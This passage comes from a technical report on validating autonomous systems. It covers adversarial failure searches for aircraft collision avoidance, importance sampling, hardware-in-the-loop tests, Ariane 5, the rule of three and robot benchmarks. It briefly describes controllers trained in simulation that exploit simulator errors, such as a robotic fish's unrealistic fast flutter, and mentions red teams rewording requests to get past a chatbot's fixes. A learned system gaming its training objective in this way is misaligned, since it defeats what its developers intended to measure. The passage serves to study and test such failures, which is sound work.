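The search was more useful for showing how failures happen. In several encounters, two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that the simulated pilots took to respond. One pilot, now below the other aircraft, then began the climb that ACAS X had ordered. With three aircraft, the search exposed a fault in how the systems exchange messages in pairs to settle who climbs and who descends. In rare cases all three received conflicting messages and ended up with the same instruction, so they didn't move apart vertically. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on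 it, which is good evidence that the search can find real faults.

A variant of the method runs two systems side by side and rewards the learner when only one of them fails. From 2,700 starting positions, it found 28 flight paths on which only ACAS X failed and 39 on which only TCAS failed. ACAS X tends to warn pilots later, which avoids unnecessary alerts but leaves less time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast. Developers can use the same comparison to check whether a new version has broken something that used to work.

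### Turning provoked failures into a failure rate

A list of failures helps a developer fix a system, but a buyer or regulator also wants to know how often they will happen. Importance sampling makes failures more common in the test and then corrects for having done so. Each failure gets a weight of p/q, where p is the probability of its conditions in ordinary use and q is their probability in the test. The estimated failure rate over N trials is

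P = (1/N) × (sum of p/q over the trials that failed)

Suppose one drive in 1,000 is on ice, and a tester runs 1,000 trials, all on ice. Ice is then 1,000 times as common in the test as in ordinary driving, so each crash has a weight of 1/1,000. If the car crashes 50 times, the estimated crash rate is 50 × (1/1,000) / 1,000 = 0.00005, or one crash in 20,000 drives. Seeing 50 crashes under ordinary conditions would take about a million trials.

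This estimate is too low if the car can also crash on dry roads, because the test never includes dry roads. The method works only if every condition that can cause a failure has some chance of appearing in the test. A common safeguard, called a defensive mixture, is to draw some trials from ordinary conditions. If half of the 1,000 trials are ordinary, an icy crash has a weight of about 1/500 and a dry one has a weight of 2. About 25 icy crashes would again contribute 0.00005 to the estimate, but a single dry crash would add 0.002, raising it from one crash in 20,000 drives to about one in 500. Corso and colleagues treat large weights as a sign that the tester has chosen the test conditions badly.

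Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, turn the weighted results into an upper limit on the failure rate. They first learn roughly where the failures lie, then concentrate the trials there while keeping a share of ordinary ones. In the ideal case, doubling the trials halves the margin of error, whereas ordinary sampling needs four times as many trials to halve it. The certification company DNV, which took part in this work, explains in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* that such a limit depends on the simulator resembling the real system and on the assumed mix of ordinary conditions being right.

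Traffic is harder because many drivers each make many choices. If a tester makes 50 of those choices twice as likely as usual, a trial that includes all of them has a weight of 1/2⁵⁰, or about one in 10¹⁵. Weights then vary so much between trials that the estimate becomes useless. In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) avoid this by letting most simulated drivers behave normally and changing only a few of them at critical moments. This works because most crashes involve few vehicles. In the United States in 2018, crashes involving only one or two vehicles accounted for 91.5% of traffic deaths.

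In a follow-up, *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues trained the surrounding drivers to choose those moments. They tested a simulated self-driving car on 400-metre stretches of two-lane highway. It crashed in about 1.6 out of 10 million runs in ordinary traffic and in 3.2 out of 1,000 in hostile traffic, about 20,000 times as often. After weighting, the two crash rates agreed to within the precision of the test. Measuring the rate to within 30% took 190 million runs in ordinary traffic and an average of 91,000 in hostile traffic.

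Weighting can't correct for conditions missing from the data on ordinary use. The traffic model in the 2021 study came from drives on dry highways in daylight, so its crash rates don't cover rain or darkness.

### Human red teams

In all of these searches, somebody listed the possible disturbances beforehand. A human red team can add to the list. The organisers usually tell the team which outcomes count as failures, what access it has, what it must leave alone and how long it has. The team then tries to cause one of those outcomes and records both its successful and unsuccessful attempts. After the developers have fixed what they can, the team attacks the system again, since a fix may block one wording of a request and let through another.

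A person can notice that the definition of failure leaves something out. Someone testing a warning system may realise that persuading the operator to switch off the alarm is easier than fooling the sensor. People are also good at working out what a failure means. In the ACAS X study, the program found the near-collisions, but the researchers sorted the two-aircraft cases into types by hand, and the developers recognised the coordination fault.

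Who is on a team limits what it will find, as Williams and Scurrell argued about in-house testers. A team testing a medical assistant could include nurses and patients, who know how people describe symptoms when they are in pain or frightened. A team with access to the system's internal records will probably find faults faster, while a team with an ordinary customer account better shows what an outside attacker could do.

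Importance sampling can't turn a red team's results into a failure rate, because nobody knows q, the probability that a person would think of a particular attack. If a team breaks a chatbot in 30 out of 200 attempts, the 15% success rate depends on the team's skill as well as the chatbot's weakness. It is better to treat each success as a lead. A program can generate thousands of variations on it, and the tester can then check how often similar requests come up in ordinary use.

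### What a search can miss

Lipkis and Agogino, in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, warn that common ways of speeding up failure searches introduce "expert" bias and put independent testing at risk. The opponent can use only the disturbances an expert has chosen. In the ACAS X searches, the sensors had no noise and the pilots always obeyed after a fixed delay, so the searches couldn't find a collision caused by a wrong altitude reading or by a pilot who ignored the warning. The J-turn grid left out other vehicles and faulty steering. An outside tester who accepts the developer's simulator and list of disturbances gives up much of the technical independence that IEEE asks for.

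A search can also get stuck on one failure. Once the ACAS X learner had found a near-collision, it could earn more reward only by finding a more likely one. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) describes this as the drawback of falsification methods in general. To avoid this, testers can start the search from many different situations, as Lee and colleagues did, or reward the learner for exploring conditions it hasn't tried.

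Many of the failures that a search finds are unrealistic, and rewarding likely disturbances helps only if the probabilities are right. In some of the ACAS X near-collisions, a pilot flew hard in the wrong direction before obeying the instruction. In others, an aircraft suddenly climbed or dived towards another as they were about to pass. Lee and colleagues think this is even rarer than their model implied, because real pilots would have received an earlier alert that the simulator left out.

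Some testers also penalise implausible behaviour directly. In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) trained simulated ships to cause collisions with a ship under test, using a reward that discouraged abrupt turns. This penalty may also exclude some real failures, since a captain in trouble may well turn abruptly. A developer has an interest in calling a failure unrealistic, so someone else should judge whether it is.

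Other failures occur only because the simulator is wrong. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) uses a small number of results from the target system to correct the predictions of a simulator or another substitute that is easier to test. On driving and robot tasks, the method found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other search methods.

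When a search finds no failure, the result is hard to interpret. The learner found no near-collision in 82 of the 100 two-aircraft encounters, and Lee and colleagues couldn't tell whether none was possible or the search had missed it. Random trials under ordinary conditions give an upper limit on the failure rate, although a low limit takes many trials. An unsuccessful search gives no such limit unless the tester knows the weight of each trial.

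How reassuring a clean result is depends on how good the search is at finding failures. A tester can measure this by running the search on a system whose failures are already known. If it misses many of them, a clean result on a new system is weak evidence that the system has no failures. Chandra Shekar and colleagues made a similar check when they compared their search with the full grid.

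## What does testing on real hardware show that simulation hides?

Testing in a simulator can't find faults in anything the simulator leaves out. Simulators often leave out the computer that will run the system, the exact behaviour of its motors and sensors, and the steps that copy a trained program onto a machine. Testers add these real parts gradually, because a fault on a test bench does much less damage than a crash.

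### One cycle of a hardware-in-the-loop test

*FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026) describes a test bench for self-driving software. A workstation simulates the road and connects by network cable to the kind of small computer a car would carry.

1. The simulator works out where every vehicle is and draws what the car's cameras would see.
2. It sends the images to the car's computer, ten times a second for each camera.
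3. On that computer, one learned program locates the surrounding vehicles and another plans a path. A conventional controller turns the path into driving commands, up to 100 times a second.
4. The commands go back to the simulator, which moves the car accordingly and draws the next images.

A pure simulation can pause while the controller computes its answer. On a test bench that runs in real time, the car keeps moving, so a slow answer arrives late, as it would on a road.

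The bench also lets a tester cause faults on purpose. Yuan and Kurdahi delayed and dropped camera images, misaligned the cameras and flipped single bits in the processor. When they raised the share of lost images from 1% to 10%, the success rate fell from 97% to 55% for overtaking, but only from just under 100% to 94% for following another car. A tester who tried only car-following would have judged the system robust. The researchers chose the loss rates, so these results don't show how often a real car loses images.

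### From simulation to field trials

Between the test bench and the road, some developers add a stage in which a real vehicle drives through simulated surroundings.

| Stage | What is real | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pure simulation | The control program | Bad decisions, across thousands of situations | Faults in anything the simulator leaves out |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | The onboard computer, and sometimes sensors or motors | Late, lost or corrupted data, and an overloaded computer | Errors in the simulated physics |
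| Vehicle-in-the-loop | The whole vehicle | How the brakes, motors and steering respond | How the sensors cope with real surroundings |
| Field trial | Everything | Faults that nobody thought to simulate | Rare failures, because trials are slow and few |

The middle stages also need checking, which researchers do by repeating some of the tests on a real road. *Open-Source Autonomous Driving System Analysis and Multi-Disciplinary Hardware-in-the-Loop Research Paradigm* (2026) cautions that agreement between the two sets of results for one platform and scenario may not hold for another.

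The names of the stages also vary. *Precise Aggressive Aerial Maneuvers with Sensorimotor Policies* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses "hardware-in-the-loop" to mean flying a real drone through an imaginary gap. Cameras in the room track the drone, and software generates the images it would see if the gap were there. The drone can miss the gap without breaking anything. This tests the motors in real air but not the drone's own camera, so the researchers also flew it through physical gaps that left 5 centimetres to spare on each side. It got through in 29 of 30 trials with the gap rolled by up to 60 degrees, and in 27 of 30 at steeper angles.

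### Delay

A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 3 metres in 100 milliseconds. If its position estimate is 100 milliseconds old, the controller steers as if the car were 3 metres behind its actual position. A programmer can add this delay to a simulator, but has to measure the real hardware to know how long it should be.

The delay also varies from one cycle to the next. Suppose a computer takes 10 milliseconds in 99 out of 100 cycles and 200 milliseconds in the remaining one. The average delay is about 12 milliseconds, in which the car travels 36 centimetres, but in the slow cycle it travels 6 metres.

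In *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing*, Maghsoumi and Fallah (2026) argue that the worst delay often matters more than the average for a racing car, because it drives near the limit of its tyres' grip. They warn that small errors can combine, as when a late position estimate makes the car steer too sharply and the tyres then slide further than the simulator predicted. They therefore want developers to publish the whole distribution of delays, along with the computer and control rates used.

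They also describe a "performance flip", in which the controller that ranks first in simulation does worse than its rivals on a real car. A developer who relies on the simulation ranking may release the wrong controller. The paper reports no new trials, and its graph of a car suddenly losing stability as delay increases is an illustration rather than measured data. A tester with a hardware-in-the-loop bench could measure such a curve by increasing the delay a few milliseconds at a time.

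### Reduced precision and the loss of Ariane 5

Developers usually train a controller on a powerful computer and run it on a small one, so they may shrink it by storing its numbers with fewer digits or removing some of the network's weights. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, measured the effect of removing weights from a neural network that predicts how a four-legged robot will move. With 30% of its weights removed, the network kept 90% of its skill at predicting one step ahead but only 39% at predicting 100 steps (two seconds) ahead, because each prediction was the input for the next and the errors built up. Brief retraining restored the lost skill.

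Each action a controller takes changes what its sensors measure next, so its errors can build up, although feedback often corrects them. Checking a compressed controller one output at a time can therefore miss a problem that appears when it runs continuously.

Number formats also have hard limits. A signed 16-bit integer can't hold a number above 32,767. In June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket swerved, broke up and exploded less than a minute after lift-off. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to a failed conversion from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit integer.

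The conversion took place in the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. The number, which was related to horizontal velocity, was too large for the new format. The unit's computer shut down, as its specification required after any such error. The backup unit ran identical software and had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then processed the failed unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that hadn't happened.

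The software came from Ariane 4, which gained horizontal velocity only a fifth as fast. The faulty calculation was part of a procedure for aligning the unit before launch, and it served no purpose after Ariane 5 lifted off.

Engineers had run many closed-loop simulations of the flight with real equipment, but they had replaced both inertial units with software models. They had originally planned to include the real units and changed their minds in 1992, for four reasons:

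- They considered the units fully tested on their own.
- The electronics that would feed the units artificial signals weren't precise enough.
- A real unit can't imitate its own failures on demand.
- The units worked in steps of 1 millisecond and the simulation in steps of 6.

The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board accepted that the arguments for leaving the units out of the tests were technically valid, but thought it would have been better to give up some accuracy and test the whole system. It found that including the units could have exposed the fault, and it recommended a test facility with "as much real equipment as technically feasible".

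Testing real equipment wouldn't have been enough on its own to reveal the fault. The supplier had tested the real units rigorously, but never with Ariane 5's flight path, which the partners had agreed to leave out of the specification. Earlier simulations had used the new flight path, but without the unit's real software. After the accident, investigators reproduced the failure on a computer by running that software with the actual flight data.

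People wrote Ariane's software by hand, but a learned controller can run into the same problem if its developers test the parts separately.

### The dancing humanoid

*From Festival Video to the Stage* (Shehata, 2026) describes a project to teach a commercial humanoid robot Awa Odori, a Japanese festival dance. The routine lasts 43 seconds, with the arms raised and the weight often on one leg. Shehata trained a series of controllers in simulation and tried each one on the robot.

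Some controllers that did very well in simulation made the real robot tremble, veer and fall. The cause was incorrect settings in the file used to transfer the controller to the robot. Besides the trained network, this file contains settings that the robot applies, such as how stiffly each joint should hold its position. During training, the simulator randomly varies physical properties so that the controller learns to cope with differences between the simulated and real robots. Under certain conditions, this randomisation also corrupted the settings in the file.

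The file still loaded normally and contained the right network, so no error message appeared. Exporting the controller again made the robot unstable in a different way. Discovering this kind of fault required the robot, but once Shehata had found the cause, an automated check could identify a bad file without the robot, and a repair took seconds. Shehata hasn't published the exact conditions that trigger the fault, so other teams will find it harder to check whether they have it.

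Even apart from the files, high simulation scores were a poor guide to performance on the robot. The first version completed 98.3% of its simulated runs but fell in every logged trial on the robot, typically after about ten seconds. The length of the dance explains little of this gap. The simulated runs lasted only 10 seconds and the full dance lasts 43, but a controller with a 98.3% chance of surviving each 10-second stretch would complete the full dance about 93% of the time.

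One likely cause was sensor drift, in which a robot's estimate of its own position gradually moves away from its true position. A controller that relies on the estimate will follow the error. The usual simulated noise doesn't prepare a controller for this, because it averages to zero. For the third version, Shehata added an error that stayed constant throughout each simulated run. The training score fell from 40.3 to 35.4, but the robot danced unsupported on a hard floor for 22 seconds, the longest so far.

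Shehata calls this a controlled comparison with the second version, but other things had also changed. The second version had danced on a foam mat, where every version tended to fall. Shehata also reports using checked files from the third version onwards, so corrupted files may have contributed to the earlier failures.

*A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) warns that safeguards in real-world tests can hide a model's true performance. For example, the humanoid's trial log lists two runs of the second version as full completions, although somebody was steadying the robot by hand.

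Shehata then made the dance itself easier, mainly by reducing the leg movements. The fifth version completed the routine three times in a row without a safety rope, and a later one danced for 9.7 minutes. In a recording from October 2026, the robot finished the long routine about 1.5 metres behind where it started. The same controller had drifted less three months earlier, and Shehata suspects that the robot's calibration had changed. A hardware result can go out of date even if nobody changes the software.

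### Why controllers exploit a simulator's errors

If a simulator overrates some way of moving, training will tend to find it, because training favors whatever raises the score. The controller's score is then inflated, much as luck inflates the score of the best of many versions. Running more trials in the same simulator averages out luck but not the simulator's errors.

Maloney, Ramchandani and colleagues (2026), in *All You Need Is Low Fidelity*, give an example from a soft robotic fish with a single motor. Their simulator calculates thrust from the speed of the tail alone:

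v = A × 2πf, and thrust is proportional to v²

where A is the size of the stroke and f is the number of strokes per second. A 30-degree stroke once a second therefore produces the same thrust as a 3-degree stroke ten times a second. A real fish gets its thrust from swirling water that this simulator leaves out, and it makes large, visible strokes. But a controller that could command the motor freely settled on the fast flutter. Limiting the motor's speed didn't help, because the controller made the strokes smaller and faster still.

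The researchers had measured how the water behaved only for strokes between 1 and 4 per second, so they made the controller choose the settings of a rhythm generator that couldn't go much faster. In simulation, 97% of the power in the tail's motion then stayed below 4 strokes per second, compared with 44% for the unrestricted controller. The real robotic fish came within 5 centimetres of the target in 11 of 22 undisturbed trials.

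A simulator's errors do the most harm when the controller depends on them. Maloney and colleagues never tried the unrestricted controller on the real fish, so nobody knows whether the flutter would have failed. The restricted controller worked despite a large error elsewhere in the simulator, whose motor was far stronger and more responsive than the real fish's.

Improving a simulator's average accuracy may not prevent controllers trained in it from failing elsewhere. Singh retrained 18 copies of a published learned simulator with new motion data, and all 18 predicted the robot's movements one and eight steps ahead better than the original. Singh then trained controllers in the copies and tested them in a separate physics simulator, where controllers from 13 of the 18 copies failed. One possible reason is that an accuracy test covers only recorded movements, while a controller in training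 also tries others. Singh used no real robot, so these results show a gap between two simulators, not between simulation and reality.

### A boat that behaved as predicted

Simulation can predict field results well if the developers measure the hardware first. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception*, Batista, Aravecchia and Pradalier (2026) trained a controller for a small boat that collects floating waste. They tested it on 15 targets under each of 14 conditions, such as a weakened thruster, an off-centre load or errors in the target's position. They ran all 210 trials both in simulation and on the water. A trial succeeded if the boat's centre passed within 15 centimetres of the target on the first approach.

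| Conditions | Successes in simulation | Successes on the water |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Twelve conditions with the main controller | 180 of 180 | 179 of 180 |
| A controller trained without the thrust limit | 14 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| The same controller, with position data 100 milliseconds late | 10 of 15 | 9 of 15 |

The thrust limit in the table came from a chip on the boat that restricts how quickly thrust can change, so going from full reverse to full forward takes up to two seconds. The original simulator didn't include this limit. The researchers found it by measuring the signals the chip sent to the motors, then added it to the simulator and trained the main controller with it. They also trained a second controller without the limit to see how much the omission mattered.

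The second controller made the boat swing from side to side. The boat turned about 2.2 radians more than necessary both in simulation and on the water, compared with about 0.2 for the main controller. The simulated and real results agreed closely because the simulator used for testing now included the limit. The gap in successes, 14 against 11, could be due to chance.

With the main controller, a 100-millisecond delay in the position data made almost no difference. The researchers had trained the boat to stay below 0.6 metres per second. At that speed it travels 6 centimetres in 100 milliseconds, well within the 15-centimetre tolerance. The car in the earlier example would travel 3 metres in the same time.

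The simulation predicted energy use less accurately. With an off-centre load, the boat used about 15% more thruster effort on the water than in simulation, so a developer who relied on the simulation could overestimate how long the battery would last.

The matched trials also left out the camera. In both settings, software calculated the target's position and passed it to the controller, because Batista and colleagues couldn't simulate outdoor light and reflections faithfully. The close agreement therefore applies to steering, not to finding waste. The team tested the camera in separate field trials. The onboard computer took about a quarter of a second to process each image, so they recorded when the camera took each picture and corrected the target's position for the boat's movement since then.

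### Who runs the hardware test

A test on real hardware is not independent if the system's developer runs it. The researchers who trained the controllers for the humanoid, the fish and the boat also ran the trials, chose the conditions and decided what counted as success. The same concern applies to the two real J-turns from the previous section.

Some choices about how to run the trials protect the machine. Shehata, for example, ran no trials with the robot's battery below 30% to 40%, but a customer might use the robot at a lower charge. Maloney and colleagues placed the fish's targets by hand, and they warn readers not to treat their counts as an unbiased success rate.

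An outsider can also test independently without hardware. Singh, who had no part in building the walking-robot simulator, audited it from public files, mostly on a 2017 laptop. Singh found that the published evaluation code supplied each command one step late, an error anyone could have caught by comparing the code with the data.

Hardware-in-the-loop testing can help outsiders test a system whose code is secret. The developer can hand over the onboard computer as a sealed unit, and the tester can connect it to their own simulator and choose the roads, weather and faults. If the developer also supplies the simulator, its errors may affect the tests, including any errors that the controller has learned to exploit.

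## How many real trials does a reliability claim need?

Trials on real hardware are slow and expensive, so researchers tend to run few of them. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) put the usual number in robot studies at 20 to 40. Even if nobody skews the evidence in the system's favour, a result from so few trials is consistent with a wide range of true reliabilities.

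### What 20 trials can show

Suppose a robot succeeds in 18 of 20 trials. Its observed success rate is 90%, but its true reliability could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 99%, the 95% confidence interval. A robot with a true reliability of 68% would get 18 or more successes only about 2.5% of the time, and one with a reliability of 99% would get 18 or fewer about as rarely. The true reliability could still be outside this range, but a result this extreme would then be even less likely.

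With 180 successes in 200 trials, the range narrows to between 85% and 94%.

Small samples are just as weak for comparing two systems. If one robot succeeds in 18 of 20 trials and another in 14 of 20, the difference could be due to chance, because two robots that are both 80% reliable would differ by four or more successes about one time in six.

### The rule of three

A record without any failures is easier to analyse. If each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible, we look for the p at which this chance has dropped to 5%:

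(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in 300 trials can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. The 95% describes the test rather than the system. A system with a failure rate of 1% would fail at least once in about 95% of such tests. When there are very few trials, the tester needs the exact formula. The humanoid robot in the previous section completed its dance three times in a row without a safety rope, which rules out only a reliability below about 37%.

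Each failure raises the number of trials needed.

| Failures seen | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) | Trials needed to show a rate below 1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.0/n | 300 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 470 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 630 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 780 |

A good system can easily fail such a test. One with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. A developer will be tempted to restart the count after each failure, but with enough restarts almost any system will produce 300 successful trials in a row. The tester therefore has to fix the number of trials and permitted failures before testing begins.

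The rule also applies only if the trials are independent and run under conditions like those the claim covers. Driving down the same dry street 300 times provides little evidence about the failure rate in a city.

### Deaths on the road

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car has a death rate no higher than that, a developer would need about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

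At the time, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles on their own without a death. By the rule of three, their death rate could still have been around 230 per 100 million miles, more than 200 times the human rate.

Accepting lower confidence reduces the required mileage less than one might hope. Kalra and Paddock mention that the car industry sometimes uses 50% confidence for vehicle components, but by their formula, even that level would require about 64 million miles.

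Those figures assume that nobody dies, and they only put an upper limit on the death rate. Measuring the rate takes far longer. To estimate it to within 20%, a tester has to observe about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths, where 1.96 is the number of standard errors on each side of a 95% interval. At the human death rate, that takes 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. The required number of deaths doesn't depend on how safe the car is, so a car that is twice as safe needs twice as many miles.

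More common harms are practical to test for. Drivers caused 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would support a claim that a system matches them.

The report's conclusion that it is impossible to prove safety this way before release depends on the size of the fleet. Ten thousand cars could cover 275 million miles in under seven weeks. But a company with that many cars on public roads has more or less released them already, with everyone else on those roads taking part in the test.

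### A billion hours

Aviation has a much stricter requirement. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses the requirement that an airliner have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour, or one in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems. The requirement formally excluded software faults, but Littlewood and Strigini thought it unreasonable to exempt software when everything else has to meet a numerical requirement.

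The rule of three gives 3 billion hours of failure-free operation, which would take 1,000 aircraft flying without a break more than 340 years.

Fixing faults doesn't avoid the problem. Littlewood and Strigini give data from the testing of a military-style command and control program, in which engineers tried to fix each fault as it appeared. The estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units of running time after 40 failures and 1,054 after 130. Reliability had improved less than fourfold, while total testing time had grown almost twelvefold.

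They explain this by differences in how often faults cause failures. A fault that often causes failures shows up early and gets fixed, so the remaining faults cause failures less often, and removing each of them improves the program less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. No statistical model can make up for this, because the information isn't in the data.

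Littlewood and Strigini also considered other evidence, such as good engineering practice and calculations based on a system's structure. Combining it with testing supports somewhat higher claims, but they judged that nothing available could establish ultra-high reliability for complex software. They were writing about handwritten programs, but their argument about testing applies equally to learned systems because it depends only on counting failures.

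### Why an update weakens the evidence

A record of failure-free miles applies only to the version that drove them. Littlewood and Strigini point out that most reliability models assume every fix works, although a fix can introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one by any amount. They see no way to gain confidence in the fix except to run the new version for a long time without a failure.

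Suppose the fleet of 100 cars gets new software every month, so each version drives about 1.8 million miles. If nobody dies, the evidence from that version alone shows only that its death rate is below about 160 per 100 million miles, 150 times the human rate. Decades of testing this way would not lower that limit for any version.

Throwing away all the old evidence is too strict if the new version behaves almost exactly like the old one. With conventional software, an engineer can sometimes show that a change affects only one part of the program. This is harder with a learned system, because retraining can change weights throughout the network and may shift behaviour in situations unrelated to the update. A developer can rerun old tests to look for such shifts, but those tests probably don't cover the rarest failures.

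### Correcting simulations with a few real trials

Importance sampling reduces the number of trials needed, but testers usually do it in a simulator, which has errors. In October 2025, Badithela and colleagues proposed SureSim, a way to measure and correct for those errors.

The tester runs a small number of real trials and repeats each one in simulation with the same object in the same position. These are the pairs. The tester also runs many further simulations. In the simplest version, the estimate of real performance is

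μ = (1/N) Σ fⱼ + (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − fᵢ)

The first term is the average score f over the N further simulations. The second is the average difference between the real score Y and the simulated score f over the n pairs.

Suppose there are 20 pairs, and the robot succeeds in 18 of the simulated trials (90%) but only 14 of the real ones (70%). The correction is −20 percentage points. If the robot succeeds in 85% of the further simulations, the estimate of its real success rate is 85 − 20 = 65%.

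The estimate is lower than the 70% in the real trials because it allows for the 20 paired cases probably being a little easier than average. In simulation, the robot did better on those cases (90%) than on the rest (85%). This reasoning works only if the tester picks the paired cases at random.

How much the simulations help depends on whether the simulator predicts individual cases correctly. The table shows two invented sets of results with the same 18 and 14 successes. The last column gives the standard error of the final estimate, assuming enough further simulations that they add almost nothing to the error.

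| Simulator | Both succeed | Only the simulated robot succeeds | Only the real robot succeeds | Both fail | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Too optimistic, but consistent | 14 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 9 points |
| Wrong in both directions | 12 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 13 points |

The 20 real trials on their own have a standard error of 10 points. With the first simulator, the 20 pairs are therefore as informative as about 26 real trials. The second simulator makes the estimate worse, so the tester would do better to ignore it.

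### What SureSim saved

Badithela and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm that picked up about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and placed them in a target spot. They scored each attempt from 0 to 1, with partial credit for a successful grasp. One controller had learned from 200 demonstrations with a single toy tomato, and the researchers wanted to know how well it would handle other objects.

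With 60 pairs and 700 further simulations, the 90% confidence interval for the tomato controller's average score was 0.16 wide, compared with 0.187 from the real trials alone. An interval that narrow would have taken over 25% more effort on the robot without simulation, by the researchers' measure. For π₀, a more general model they had trained further on seven objects, the saving was over 20%.

More simulations couldn't increase the savings much, because the correction comes from only 60 pairs and adding more simulations doesn't reduce its uncertainty. For π₀, the benefit levelled off after about 500 simulations.

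In one case the simulations didn't help. π₀'s average real score rose to 0.98 when the researchers left out its most difficult starting position, and the simulator could no longer predict which attempts would go badly. The correlation between paired scores was about zero. The differences within pairs varied twice as much as the real scores, as with the second simulator in the table, so real trials alone gave the narrower interval.

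This matters for reliability claims because the method failed on the most reliable system. When a robot nearly always succeeds, a simulator is useful only if it can predict the few failures, and those are probably the hardest thing to simulate.

The statistical guarantee also assumes that the paired and further cases come from the same population. In these experiments, the researchers filtered a public library for objects that resembled the real ones and used them in the further simulations, so the guarantee depends on how close that resemblance is.

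### Blind comparisons across laboratories

Labs can also get more real trials by sharing the work. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) uses a network of seven universities that own the same kind of robot arm, and borrows Chatbot Arena's idea of anonymous comparisons.

1. An evaluator at one of the universities asks a central server for two controllers, and the server picks them at random without naming them.
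2. The evaluator arranges a scene and makes up a task, such as putting a particular object in a bowl.
3. The evaluator runs both controllers one after the other, starting from conditions that are as similar as possible.
4. The evaluator gives each one a progress score from 0 to 100, chooses the better one and explains the choice.

Because evaluators don't know whose controller they are running, they can't easily favour their own. They also choose the tasks, so a developer can't prepare for a fixed list.

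The server turns the choices into a ranking. In the standard method, the Bradley–Terry model, each controller has an ability θ, and the probability that A beats B is

1 / (1 + e^−(θA − θB))

The software finds the abilities that best fit all the results. Atreya and colleagues extended the model to account for task difficulty, since a task that is too easy or too hard doesn't separate good controllers from bad ones.

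RoboArena ranked seven controllers using 612 pairwise comparisons. To check the ranking, the evaluators also ran the other five controllers on each task, for a total of 4,284 trials. RoboArena's ranking matched the results of this full set better than did a conventional evaluation with 17 fixed tasks, and about 100 comparisons were enough for a good match. The check somewhat favored RoboArena, because the full set used the same tasks and evaluators as its comparisons.

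The arrangement has gaps as an independent test. Developers run their controllers on their own computers, and the robot connects to them over the internet. This protects trade secrets, but the evaluator can't verify that the controller stays the same. The researchers also haven't tested what happens if an evaluator deliberately submits false results.

### Simulators that reproduce the ranking

RoboArena gave other researchers a real-world ranking to check their simulators against. *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) turns a few minutes of video of a real scene into a simulated copy in which a robot can move objects. The researchers copied six real scenes and compared the same controllers' simulated and real scores. The average correlation was 0.9, where 1 means that simulated scores rise in an exact straight line with real ones, and the lowest for any scene was 0.81. The correlation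 with RoboArena's scores was 0.98.

To get these results, the researchers first had to train every controller further on about 350 simulated demonstrations from other scenes. Without this training, the correlation was too low to rank the controllers accurately. The controller tested in the simulator is therefore slightly different from the one a customer would get. Three of the researchers also work at Physical Intelligence, which developed the π₀ models in the test.

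*RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses a learned video model instead of a physics simulator. The model generates what the robot's cameras would see after each movement, and the controller responds to the generated images. GPT-4o then grades the video from 0 to 5. Across eight controllers and 4,186 generated videos, these scores correlated with RoboArena's at r = 0.989. The evaluation took about 100 hours on a single high-end chip. Jain and colleagues had found an earlier video model too unreliable for this kind of evaluation because it often distorted objects as the robot touched them.

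The RoboWorld score differs from a success rate because it allows for errors by the video model. If the model makes an object vanish after the robot has touched it, the controller still gets 3 or 4 points. When Jeon and colleagues used plain success rates instead, the correlation fell to 0.901. With only eight controllers, that figure is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.54 to 0.98.

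X Square Robot's *X2Real Technical Report* (2026) describes a newer benchmark and reports a correlation of 0.84 between simulated and real scores for a controller trained only on real data.

### Why a correct ranking isn't a failure rate

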